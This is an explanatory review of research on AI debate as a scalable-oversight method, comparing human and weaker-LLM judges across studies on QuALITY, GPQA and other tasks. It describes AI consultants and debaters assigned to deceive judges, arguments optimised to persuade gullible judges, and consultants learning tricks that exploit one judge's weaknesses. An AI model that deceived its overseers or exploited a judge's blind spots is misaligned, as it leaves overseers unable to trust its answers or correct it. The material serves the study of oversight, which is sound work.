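# Can experiments with weaker AI judges tell us about human oversight of superhuman AI?

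## The question and the experiments with human judges up to 2023

Scalable oversight means methods meant to let a less capable supervisor accurately supervise a more capable AI. Developers steer today's language models largely by asking people which outputs are better, which works only as long as those people can tell a good output from one that merely looks good. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want supervision that stays effective when people can no longer tell the difference, including when a model has knowledge its supervisors lack or is trying to mislead them.

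Debate is one proposed way to oversee superhuman AI. Two equally capable AIs defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks one. The judge should eventually be a person, but people are slow and expensive. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore used a weaker large language model as the judge (an LLM judge) and drawn conclusions about human judges from its performance. Whether this is justified depends on the conclusion.

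### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so the agents can train against each other as Go programs do. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the winning strategy. The paper treats this claim as empirical.

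One of their examples shows how a weak judge could settle a question far beyond the judge's own ability. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a number so large that nobody could count them all. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which implies a figure for the upper half. If her total is false, the figure for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob chooses again, and they soon disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

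The general version replaces the person with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows only moderately with the length of the question $q$. A judge who answers alone can handle the problems in the class P. A judge who checks one agent's evidence $x$ can handle NP, the questions of the form $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$. If two agents alternate for polynomially many turns, the form becomes $\exists x_0 \forall x_1 \exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots)$, which covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem assumes that the agents play optimally and that the judge never errs on the small step it has to judge. It does not show that people are such judges, and Irving and colleagues worried that a person might simply believe whatever fits their prior views.

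In Irving and colleagues' only formal experiment, the judge was a small neural network. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. Given six random pixels, the network named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying program chose the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false label in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the network chose among ten digits on its own but between two in the debate. The programs had more information than the judge, which stood in for better reasoning because no AI at the time could reason better than people on tasks of interest. Irving and colleagues also expected human judges' time to be expensive. They suggested that a trained model could predict human verdicts and judge most debates, and that its accuracy could be measured by showing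 the same debate to the model and to a person.

A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* for studying the people first. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so the paper proposed that humans play the AI debaters. Irving and Askell also suggested, only as an intuition, that debate would make a good judge better and a biased one worse, with a threshold of ability somewhere between. If that is right, replacing human judges with models is risky, because a model and a person on opposite sides of the threshold would give opposite results for the same method. The model's results alone would not show which side people are on.

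### Consultancy and sandwiching

Testing whether debate helps requires a baseline. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common training method in which people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. If the raters can't tell true from false, RLHF rewards answers for sounding true. Consultancy makes this danger explicit by instructing the adviser to deceive the judge in half the sessions. Michael and colleagues note that an ordinary model trained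 with RLHF may well be right more than half the time, so a method that beats consultancy does not necessarily beat current practice.

Researchers also cannot grade answers to questions that nobody can answer. Sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues adopted from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, avoids this problem by using tasks on which a model already beats a typical person but falls short of an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts take part only at the end, when they grade the answers. If non-experts can reach expert level this way, on the first attempt and across many tasks, there is some reason to hope that experts could get reliable answers from a model more capable than they are.

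Their trial simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. For each of two tasks, five people answered 100 four-option questions with the help of an Anthropic chat model and another 100 without it. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about stories of around 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept participants from reading the full story. Most later debate experiments also use QuALITY.

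Participants working alone answered 57% of questions correctly on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY, which is the unaided baseline. The model alone scored 66% and 67% with its best prompting. Participants who could question the model scored 75% and 77%, and a confidence-weighted vote among them raised this to 78% and 86%. Published estimates of expert accuracy were 90% and 93.5%.

These averages exclude one participant per task, who had scored 84% and 89% without help and so left no room for the model to help. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails. More troubling for oversight, when the group's vote was at its highest level of confidence, it was still wrong on 19% of MMLU questions and 12% of QuALITY questions. The model in these experiments was trained to be helpful, though it made mistakes, whereas a debater assigned the wrong answer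 tries to persuade the judge that it is right.

### What stands in for what

No experiment of this kind has a person overseeing an AI far beyond human ability. Instead, human experts can stand in for the future AI, as Irving and Askell suggested, or a weak model can stand in for the person. Most studies also substitute an information gap, in which debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, for a capability gap, in which everyone sees the same material but the debaters reason better or know more. A capability gap is closer to the eventual problem but harder to arrange.

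Suppose an LLM judge has decided a few hundred debates. One result that might carry over to people is the level of judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer (50% for guessing between two). If the model scores 80%, perhaps a person would too. This is a strong assumption, because the level depends on how closely the judge reads, what it already knows and how easily it gives in, and people differ widely in all of these.

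Using LLM judges to rank methods requires a weaker assumption than using them to estimate human accuracy. An LLM judge could be less accurate than people with every method and still, like them, do better with debate than with consultancy. But a judge's quirks can distort the ranking. If a judge sides with the consultant with a fixed probability $d$, whatever the truth, and the consultant is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}d+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-d)=\tfrac{1}{2}$ for every value of $d$. The same credulity does less damage in a debate, where two advisers argue for opposite answers. A gullible model could therefore make debate look far better than consultancy even if people, being warier, would gain little from the second debater.

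For superhuman AI, the most important question is whether judges' accuracy rises or falls as debaters get stronger, because superhuman debaters don't exist yet and any forecast has to be extrapolated from weaker ones. A judge's peculiarities could affect this trend even more than they affect a ranking, because debaters who train against a judge get better at persuading that judge in particular.

### Human judges at New York University

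Michael and colleagues ran the most thorough study with human judges before 2024. Earlier results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (both Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that written arguments for both answers did not make human judges more accurate. However, those judges could look through the story, for 90 seconds in the first study and up to five minutes in the second, and could not ask questions. Michael and colleagues instead withheld the story from judges and let them ask questions.

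They used QuALITY questions about old science fiction stories, each with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. They kept only questions that people with 45 seconds of access to the story mostly got wrong and people with unlimited time always got right. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the system verified as genuine. A consultant got twice as much, so the judge saw about the same amount per round in both formats. The two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge asked questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop. In 91% of debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%, so the unaided baseline was effectively chance.

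Nineteen people took part, each serving as both debater and judge. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. In some of the 413 sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judge was always a person.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
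|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When humans argued, judges' accuracy was ten percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and debates were 68% as long. Michael and colleagues estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some of the questions were flawed or arguable. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and GPT-4 did so less often. Judges were right in 87% of the sessions where GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but in only 74% of those where it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to notice, while judges stayed suspicious of it even when it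 was honest.

The last column of the table shows the judges' average scores, which look worse than their accuracy. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who answered 50–50 immediately would score −1, and judges averaged better than that only in human debate. Judges who are right about four times in five can still score this badly because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and judges in all four conditions were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure.

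Human judges do better in debate than in consultancy when the debaters are human, but the GPT-4 rows show no difference when the 2023 version of GPT-4 does the arguing. The ranking of methods may therefore depend on the debaters. If an experiment with an LLM judge and weak AI debaters finds no benefit from debate, human judges might not have benefited either, and the weak debaters may be the reason.

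Michael and colleagues also see a trend in the table. With skilled people arguing instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. The evidence for this hoped-for pattern is thin, because each trend rests on two points and the accuracies with GPT-4 did not differ significantly from those in either human condition. GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill. It had been trained towards honesty, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, against 3% for people.

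Michael and colleagues' analysis of the wrong verdicts gives the trend some support. In 46% of wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and a stronger debater would presumably use it better. In 52% of wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a stronger consultant would hide it better. But these percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, and they point out that dishonest debaters would get better too.

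The judges who reached 84% accuracy learned the correct answer after every session, competed on a leaderboard and had months of practice. Their accuracy still varied. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they decided between them, and the better half were each right at least 90% of the time. The conditions were also not perfectly parallel, since debates began in February 2023 but the team added consultancy only in June and the AI debaters in July. The study tests only an information gap, and Michael and colleagues say they don't know how the result would extend to differences in reasoning or persuasive skill, or to questions on which the judge already holds a strong view.

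### Why use people, and why not

Michael and colleagues give reasons for caution about AI judges. The most concrete is that GPT-4 had probably seen the stories in training, since they are in the public domain. This does no harm when the model is a debater, since debaters may read the text anyway, but a model acting as judge might remember the plot. More generally, a judge built on a model about as capable as the debaters could ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy would then look excellent but would not measure how well debate works, and its verdicts would give the debaters no reason to argue better. Michael and colleagues thought it might help to train the judge to predict human verdicts instead of correct answers, but they were unsure that this would be enough.

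Their plan for the next stage has skilled people judge many debates, trains an AI judge on the results, and then trains AI debaters against that judge. They insist that people keep correcting the AI judge with fresh judgments as the debaters improve and the subjects change, because otherwise the debaters may learn to exploit its errors. Julian Michael returned to this point in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, saying that models were still not very good at judging or debating and that making debate work would probably take a lot of people in the loop.

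Experiments with human judges are slow. The study by Michael and colleagues took nearly a year from the first pilots to final results, which they attributed to design, engineering and logistics. Judges must also not know the answer to a question beforehand, so no participant could judge more than one question about the same story. In other fields, judges would learn the subject as they went. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a later project in which people who could not program judged arguments about code. The team dropped it after two pilots, mainly because the models did not argue competently for wrong answers.

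In December 2023, Samuel Bowman, who worked on both the sandwiching study and the New York debates, gave a talk to alignment researchers titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023). Bowman treated human supervision as the source of trust, so that whenever anyone relies on an answer, a human should have fully understood why it is correct. Bowman then asked whether human judges have blind spots that no amount of training removes. Even after months of practice, the New York judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Bowman said that "none of this works" if some flaws are beyond correction, but thought it likely that careful judges can learn to avoid any given fallacy.

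That worry is about people and counts against LLM judges only indirectly. A model may not share human blind spots, so debates before an LLM judge could go well without revealing the arguments that would fool a person.

In the same talk, Bowman described experiments without human judges, led by Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic. The debaters, versions of Claude 2, each wrote one long argument about a QuALITY story. The judge was another Claude 2, which learned from the correct answers while the debaters learned to win. Judge accuracy rose from 73% to 78% even as the debaters became more persuasive. Because the judge was learning too, we can't tell how much of the rise came from better debating. Bowman wrote on the results slide that LLM judges are likely "a good proxy for humans during training".

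The last two words of that sentence limit Bowman's claim to a judge that supplies the reward while debaters learn. He told a questioner that one would still run the system with a human judge for the highest reliability, although a simulated judge should, at convergence, work just as well. A simulated judge that is good enough to train against may not be accurate enough to measure how well people would judge. Because no person had judged the Anthropic debates, their results could not show how closely the model's verdicts matched human ones. Bowman did not dismiss work with model judges, and he co-authored *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which weaker models play the non-expert.

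## Khan et al. (2024): human and AI judges on the same task

Khan and colleagues gave human and LLM judges the same questions and the same kinds of debate, so their study shows directly which results hold for both. Some of the researchers who insist on human judges also experiment with model judges. Bowman is one, and so are two members of the New York team, who later ran debates before an LLM judge.

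### The experiment

The task, taken from the New York study, was to answer QuALITY questions about stories that the judge could not see, but here language models did all the arguing. A debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time and saw each other's arguments only afterwards. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round, so consultancies and debates had the same total word limit.

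Debaters could mark passages as quotations, and a program checked whether the words appeared in the story and labelled them verified or unverified. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a plot. With the first prompts, LLM judges gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones. They also preferred longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Khan and colleagues rewrote the prompt, enforced word limits and ran every LLM judgment with the answers in both orders. Answer order had little effect on people reading the same kinds of transcript.

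Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to make the arguments more persuasive. For each turn, the debater wrote N arguments. GPT-4-Turbo read each one next to a one-line dummy reply from the opponent and chose an answer. It had a prompt much like the judge's and no access to the story. An argument's score was the probability GPT-4-Turbo gave to the debater's answer, and only the highest-scoring argument went into the debate. This procedure never uses the correct answer, so it could also run on questions that nobody can answer. In the main comparison, N was 16, and the debaters and consultants were also GPT-4-Turbo.

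Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral. The judges trained for a week on easier questions with feedback, then worked for a week without it, whereas the New York judges learned the correct answers as they went along. The team kept 21 of the 30, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. It did not select for accuracy because it wanted to avoid relying on an answer key. The test had 47 questions and produced 953 judgments.

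### How large was debate's advantage?

The LLM judge in the main comparison was also GPT-4-Turbo.

| | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided baseline | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Debate's gain over unaided baseline | 28 points | 28 points |
| Debate's lead over consultancy | 22 points | 10 points |

Both human and LLM judges were most accurate in debate, less accurate in consultancy and least accurate unaided. The LLM judge scored 12 points below people when unaided and in debate, but 24 points below them in consultancy, so debate's lead over consultancy was more than twice as large for the LLM judge. Compared with answering unaided, hearing from a single consultant raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the LLM judge's by only 6.

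Whether debate's advantage was the same size for LLM and human judges depends partly on whether we measure it in percentage points or as the share of errors removed. Moving from consultancy to debate cut the LLM judge's error rate from 46% to 24% and people's from 22% to 12%, a reduction of a little under half in both cases. The gains over the unaided baseline were equal in percentage points, but debate removed 54% of the model's unaided errors and 70% of people's. These data give no reason to prefer either measure, so we can't clearly predict from an LLM result how many percentage points people would gain.

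The figures are also only partly comparable. The LLM judge's results all come from the 47 questions that people judged in the test. The human baseline of 60% comes from a separate experiment on 24 other questions, because a person who has judged a debate about a question cannot then answer it without being influenced by the debate. Sets of questions vary in difficulty, so the exact match between the two 28-point gains may be a coincidence.

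Human judges also used two variants of each method. In the static variant, they read a finished transcript, and in consultancy GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant. In the interactive variant, they asked the questions themselves. The 78% accuracy for consultancy appears to pool both variants, since people chose wrongly in 22% of all consultancies. Asking questions made no difference to human accuracy in debate. Debate's lead over consultancy was clear in the static variant (p = 0.001) and borderline in the interactive one (p = 0.048). The static variant more closely matches the LLM judge's consultancies, in which a model also asked the questions.

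With a single LLM judge, 47 questions is a small sample. If we treat the questions as independent trials, the standard error on debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with that judge is about ten points. There is little doubt that debate leads, because Khan and colleagues also found it ahead with each of three LLM judges on a set of 400 questions. The 12-point difference between the lead with the LLM judge and the lead with human judges is less certain.

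Pooling several judgments gives another sign that the model's mistakes in consultancy were of a different kind. A majority vote among repeated GPT-4-Turbo judgments raised accuracy by four points in debate and slightly lowered it in consultancy. Pooling people's judgments raised accuracy with both methods, to between 95% and 98% in debate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each person read a different transcript. Still, voting removes random errors but not a consistent bias, so the result fits a judge that tends to side with the consultant.

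### Stronger debaters and stronger consultants

To test whether debate improves as debaters do, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models. They varied the amount of sampling and sometimes added a step in which another model criticised a draft argument. The debaters met in a tournament before an LLM judge. Each pair argued every question twice and swapped answers in between, so that neither benefited from having the easier side. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. A debater with rating $E_1$ should beat one with rating $E_2$ in a share of debates equal to

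$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

GPT-4-Turbo with N = 16 had a rating of 141, measured against a baseline of zero for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 without extra sampling. This implies that GPT-4-Turbo wins about 69% of debates between the two.

Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The LLM judge found the right answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. Higher-rated debaters argued better for both answers, but the improvement was larger for the correct one. Accuracy also rose with debater rating when Claude 2.1 and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the tournament debates, even though GPT-4-Turbo had picked the arguments. With consultants, however, extra sampling helped those with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for true answers, so extra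 sampling mostly helps them find better deceptions.

There is much less evidence that people follow the same trend. In one additional experiment, with 32 questions and 519 judgments, people judged debates by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 with N = 4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with N = 16 (rated −60). They were less accurate than when they judged debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, as the trend predicts. But they were about equally accurate with both weaker models, even though the two are 139 rating points apart and the better one is only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that different things persuade people and LLMs. The questions also differed from those in the main test.

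So the human trend has three points, two of them nearly level. GPT-4-Turbo had also rated all the sampled arguments as convincing. No human judge in the study faced debaters optimised against human judgment, as would happen if developers trained debaters with people as judges.

### Too weak to judge, or too strong to need help

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded to the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment. Greenblatt liked the work but thought its abstract claimed too much, because the paper tested only an information gap. Greenblatt suggested physics questions as a more natural test, with a notably weaker model as the judge and that model's unaided answers as the baseline. However, no suitable judge was available. GPT-3.5 would be too weak to follow a debate, while Claude or GPT-4 would be so close to the debaters in ability that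 debate could hardly make a measurable difference.

Dan Valentine, who ran the human experiments for Khan and colleagues, largely agreed. Debate helped GPT-4-Turbo a great deal as a judge, helped Claude 2.1 slightly and had no clear effect on GPT-3.5. The team had repeatedly tried judges below GPT-4 level without success. An appendix describes the failures on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge. When Claude 2 judged GPT-4 debaters on exam questions from MMLU, it did no better than answering alone. When GPT-4 judged copies of itself on ten sets of questions, debate did worse than simpler prompting on nine of them. Debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded. Valentine gave these failures little weight because the team had spent only a few weeks on these tasks.

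A usable judge therefore had to be about as capable as GPT-4 but clearly weaker than the best debaters, which also ran on GPT-4. Hardly any model met both conditions in early 2024. An information gap avoids this problem by withholding information from a strong judge, but a person overseeing a superhuman AI may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

The range of possible judges may have been slightly wider than this exchange suggests. Charlie George and colleagues later reported some success with GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4-level debaters on knowledge questions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) call this preliminary evidence that debate can work in other domains in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Valentine proposed waiting for GPT-5 and having GPT-4 judge it on questions where the newer model was far better,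 and would think less of debate if it did not help there. Experiments with stronger debaters have not settled the question in debate's favour so far. Elasky and Nakasako tested debate with GPT-5 and Qwen models on coding and reasoning tasks and found it no better overall than a matched form of consultancy.

Greenblatt also wanted to see people debate in front of GPT-4. An AI judge facing human debaters, who may know its weaknesses, resembles a person facing AI debaters. Valentine replied that the team had done something similar, running a GPT-4 judge on the human transcripts from New York, but had left it out of the paper. The GPT-4 judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and it agreed with the human judges much more often in debate. If that is right, an experiment that uses an LLM judge to compare the two methods has a fairly good proxy for a human judge in debate and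 a poor one in consultancy.

Some of that agreement would arise anyway, because two accurate judges often agree by both being right. With the accuracies in Khan and colleagues' main comparison, people and the model would agree in 70% of debates ($0.88\times0.76+0.12\times0.24$) and 52% of consultancies if they made their mistakes independently. Valentine gave no figures, so we can't tell whether the observed agreement was higher than this. The New York debaters had also been arguing before people. Valentine expected that debaters who knew an LLM was judging them would try odd adversarial strategies, and that these might well break the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

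### A gullible judge and a calibrated one

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael praised the rising trend that Khan et al. found but objected to their comparison with consultancy. He said their LLM judge was far too easy to exploit and believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

A judge who almost always accepts the consultant's answer cannot be very accurate, because only half of those answers are correct. Let $w$ be the share of sessions in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer. If $w$ is above one half, the judge accepts a wrong answer in at least $w-\tfrac12$ of all sessions, so accuracy cannot exceed $\tfrac32-w$, a limit that does not apply to debate. At $w=0.9$ the limit is 60%. Human judges reached 78%, so they must have accepted the consultant's answer in no more than about 72% of sessions. The limit falls as consultants become more convincing, which explains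 some of the downward trend in accuracy with consultants.

Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a judge that was harder to persuade. GPT-4-Turbo without further training had sided with their consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants themselves were trained. They fine-tuned it on 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts from the New York study and from Khan and colleagues, to predict the human judges' verdicts and stated confidence. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, and its probabilities were closer to how often it was right.

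The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They first learned from transcripts of earlier debates, then practised against copies of themselves. At each of two turns, one side wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Each speech received a score based on the judge's confidence at the end, and training made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech. Consultants practised in a similar way without an opponent. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions, averaged over stages of training, was as follows.

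| Method | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, who is wrong half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two opposing consultants separately, with the two ratings averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Two opposing consultants side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can also answer each other | 77% |

Debate led single consultancy by nine points, close to the ten-point lead in both human studies and far below the 22-point lead with the gullible judge. The debaters here were much weaker and the judge asked no questions, so the match with the human studies may be partly luck. Still, we would expect this result if gullibility had inflated the 22-point lead.

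Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four points. The judge also accepted trained consultants more often, in 50% of sessions instead of 36%, but its accuracy with consultants showed no trend. Stronger debaters therefore still improved accuracy after the change of judge, but stronger consultants no longer reduced it.

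Most of debate's lead came from the judge hearing both sides, since double consultancy recovered seven of the nine points. Single-turn debates, in which neither debater can answer the other, were just as accurate as two-turn debates. This fits poorly with the original theory of debate, which relies on the honest debater refuting lies. Human judges may differ from the model here. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of their human judges' mistakes in debates, the honest debater had failed to respond adequately to the opponent.

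Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to an untrained GPT-4o. It ranked the debaters almost the same way as the trained judge did (a correlation of 0.98), but its ranking of the consultants was much less similar (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one judge, while the debaters had learned to quote more of the story. This makes it more plausible that the debate results would hold for people, though both judges were OpenAI models and no person judged these debates. The judge was also a far more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it had not read the story.

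## Kenton et al. (2024): AI judges alone, on nine tasks

Khan and colleagues compared people with models as judges, but almost entirely on one reading task. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used only LLM judges, to cut costs and try out new set-ups faster. Their study covers nine tasks with 128 questions each and four judge models, and it took about five million model calls. Although a single debate uses many calls, a study of this size would still cost far more than anyone could afford with human judges.

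### Nine tasks and four judges

Every question has two possible answers. Three tasks have an information gap because only the debaters see a text. These are QuALITY; BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the debaters also read an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

In five tasks, the judge sees everything the debaters see, so any advantage the debaters have must come from knowing more or reasoning better. These tasks are the original GPQA, MMLU exam questions, school mathematics problems, artificial logic puzzles called PrOntoQA, and TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common falsehoods from models. The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images that both the judge and the debaters can see.

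Kenton and colleagues had reason to look beyond QuALITY, because in Khan and colleagues' data, judges who saw only the debaters' quotations did better than judges who saw both quotations and arguments. The tool that checks quotations may therefore have improved accuracy more than the arguments did, and a person overseeing a superhuman AI may have no such tool.

Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, did the arguing in the main experiments. Each debate had three rounds, and for each turn the model wrote four arguments and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

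### Results by type of task

Debate beat consultancy on every task, extending the ranking that Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY. The result is less certain on the image questions, because the main text describes consultancy as significantly worse there, but an appendix excludes that task from those with a clear difference between the two methods.

Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the judge can see everything the consultant sees, it may do better by ignoring the consultant. A judge answering without help is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

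| Judge | Debate against unaided baseline, with an information gap | Debate against unaided baseline, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When only the debaters could read the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But all four judges did better when they read the article themselves. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, count this as a shortfall, because theory suggests that a debate should be about as useful as full access to the text, or more so.

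Kenton and colleagues set aside two of the judges on the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which fall in the same narrow range of usable judges that was a problem for Khan and colleagues.

The evidence from these two is weak. Keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% across two tests usually means requiring p < 0.025 in each, and the GPT-3.5 result doesn't meet that threshold. But these tasks have 640 questions in total. If we treat the questions as independent, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the experiment was very unlikely to miss a gain as large as the 28 points in Khan et al. For these judges and debaters, debate without hidden information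 had a small benefit at best.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps a weak judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This may explain why debate failed when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged itself. It less obviously explains why GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 gained so little, since Gemini Pro 1.5 was presumably better than both at most of these tasks.

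The image questions add little evidence about oversight. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, so it was both judge and debater. Its accuracy as a judge with debate did not differ significantly from its unaided accuracy (p = 0.11).

To see what happens as debaters improve, Kenton and colleagues ran a tournament with five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing from four candidate arguments. On the tasks with an information gap, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, though the rise was smaller and less regular than in Khan et al. On the text tasks without an information gap, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill.

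These debates consisted only of opening statements, so the debaters never rebutted each other. The main judge was Gemini Pro 1.5, which was at least as capable as every debater. Its results therefore show what happens as debaters approach their judge's capability, but not what happens once they exceed it, which is what matters for oversight of superhuman AI. Using Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge gave broadly similar results, but it was also more capable than some of the debaters.

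Two other checks were mildly discouraging. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one did not significantly change accuracy, which again fits poorly with the theory. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised a debater's rating without making the judge noticeably more accurate. Kenton and colleagues take the second result as weak evidence against training by debate, because picking persuasive arguments approximates such training with less compute.

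### When the AI picks its side

In ordinary use, a model argues for the answer it takes to be correct, and the danger is that a judge accepts that answer when it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues studied this with two further methods. In open consultancy, which the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger had proposed, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In open debate, which they introduced, one debater (the protagonist) chooses an answer and the opponent must defend the other.

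The team reused existing sessions for this. It asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which the consultant had defended the model's answer. In the debates, it treated whichever debater had defended that answer as the protagonist. The model's answer was correct for 88% of questions with an information gap, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of image questions.

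With a model that is usually right, overall accuracy can be a misleading measure. Let $a$ be the share of the AI's correct answers that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects. If the AI is right with probability $p$, the judge's accuracy is

$$pa+(1-p)b.$$

If a judge always believes the AI, then $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the judge scores 84% at $p=0.84$. A more sceptical judge with $a=0.85$ and $b=0.6$ (figures chosen only for illustration) scores 81%, which looks slightly worse.

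For training, the sceptical judge is much better. If the AI earns a reward whenever the judge accepts its answer, correct answers earn $a$ on average and wrong ones earn $1-b$. The difference, $a+b-1$, is the AI's incentive to answer correctly. It is 0.45 for the sceptical judge and zero for the believer, who rewards every answer the AI already favoured. Training with the believer would reinforce the AI's existing mistakes, so the judge's accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong matters a great deal.

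In open consultancy, the LLM judges behaved much like the believer. Kenton and colleagues report that the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate did somewhat worse when the protagonist was right but much better when the protagonist was wrong. The advantage when the protagonist was wrong does not show in overall accuracy, which was higher in open consultancy on tasks with an information gap. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods, while weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

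The questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 gets wrong are probably harder than average, which would lower a judge's accuracy on them with any method. Their difficulty can't easily explain debate's advantage, because the team picked out the model's mistakes the same way for both methods.

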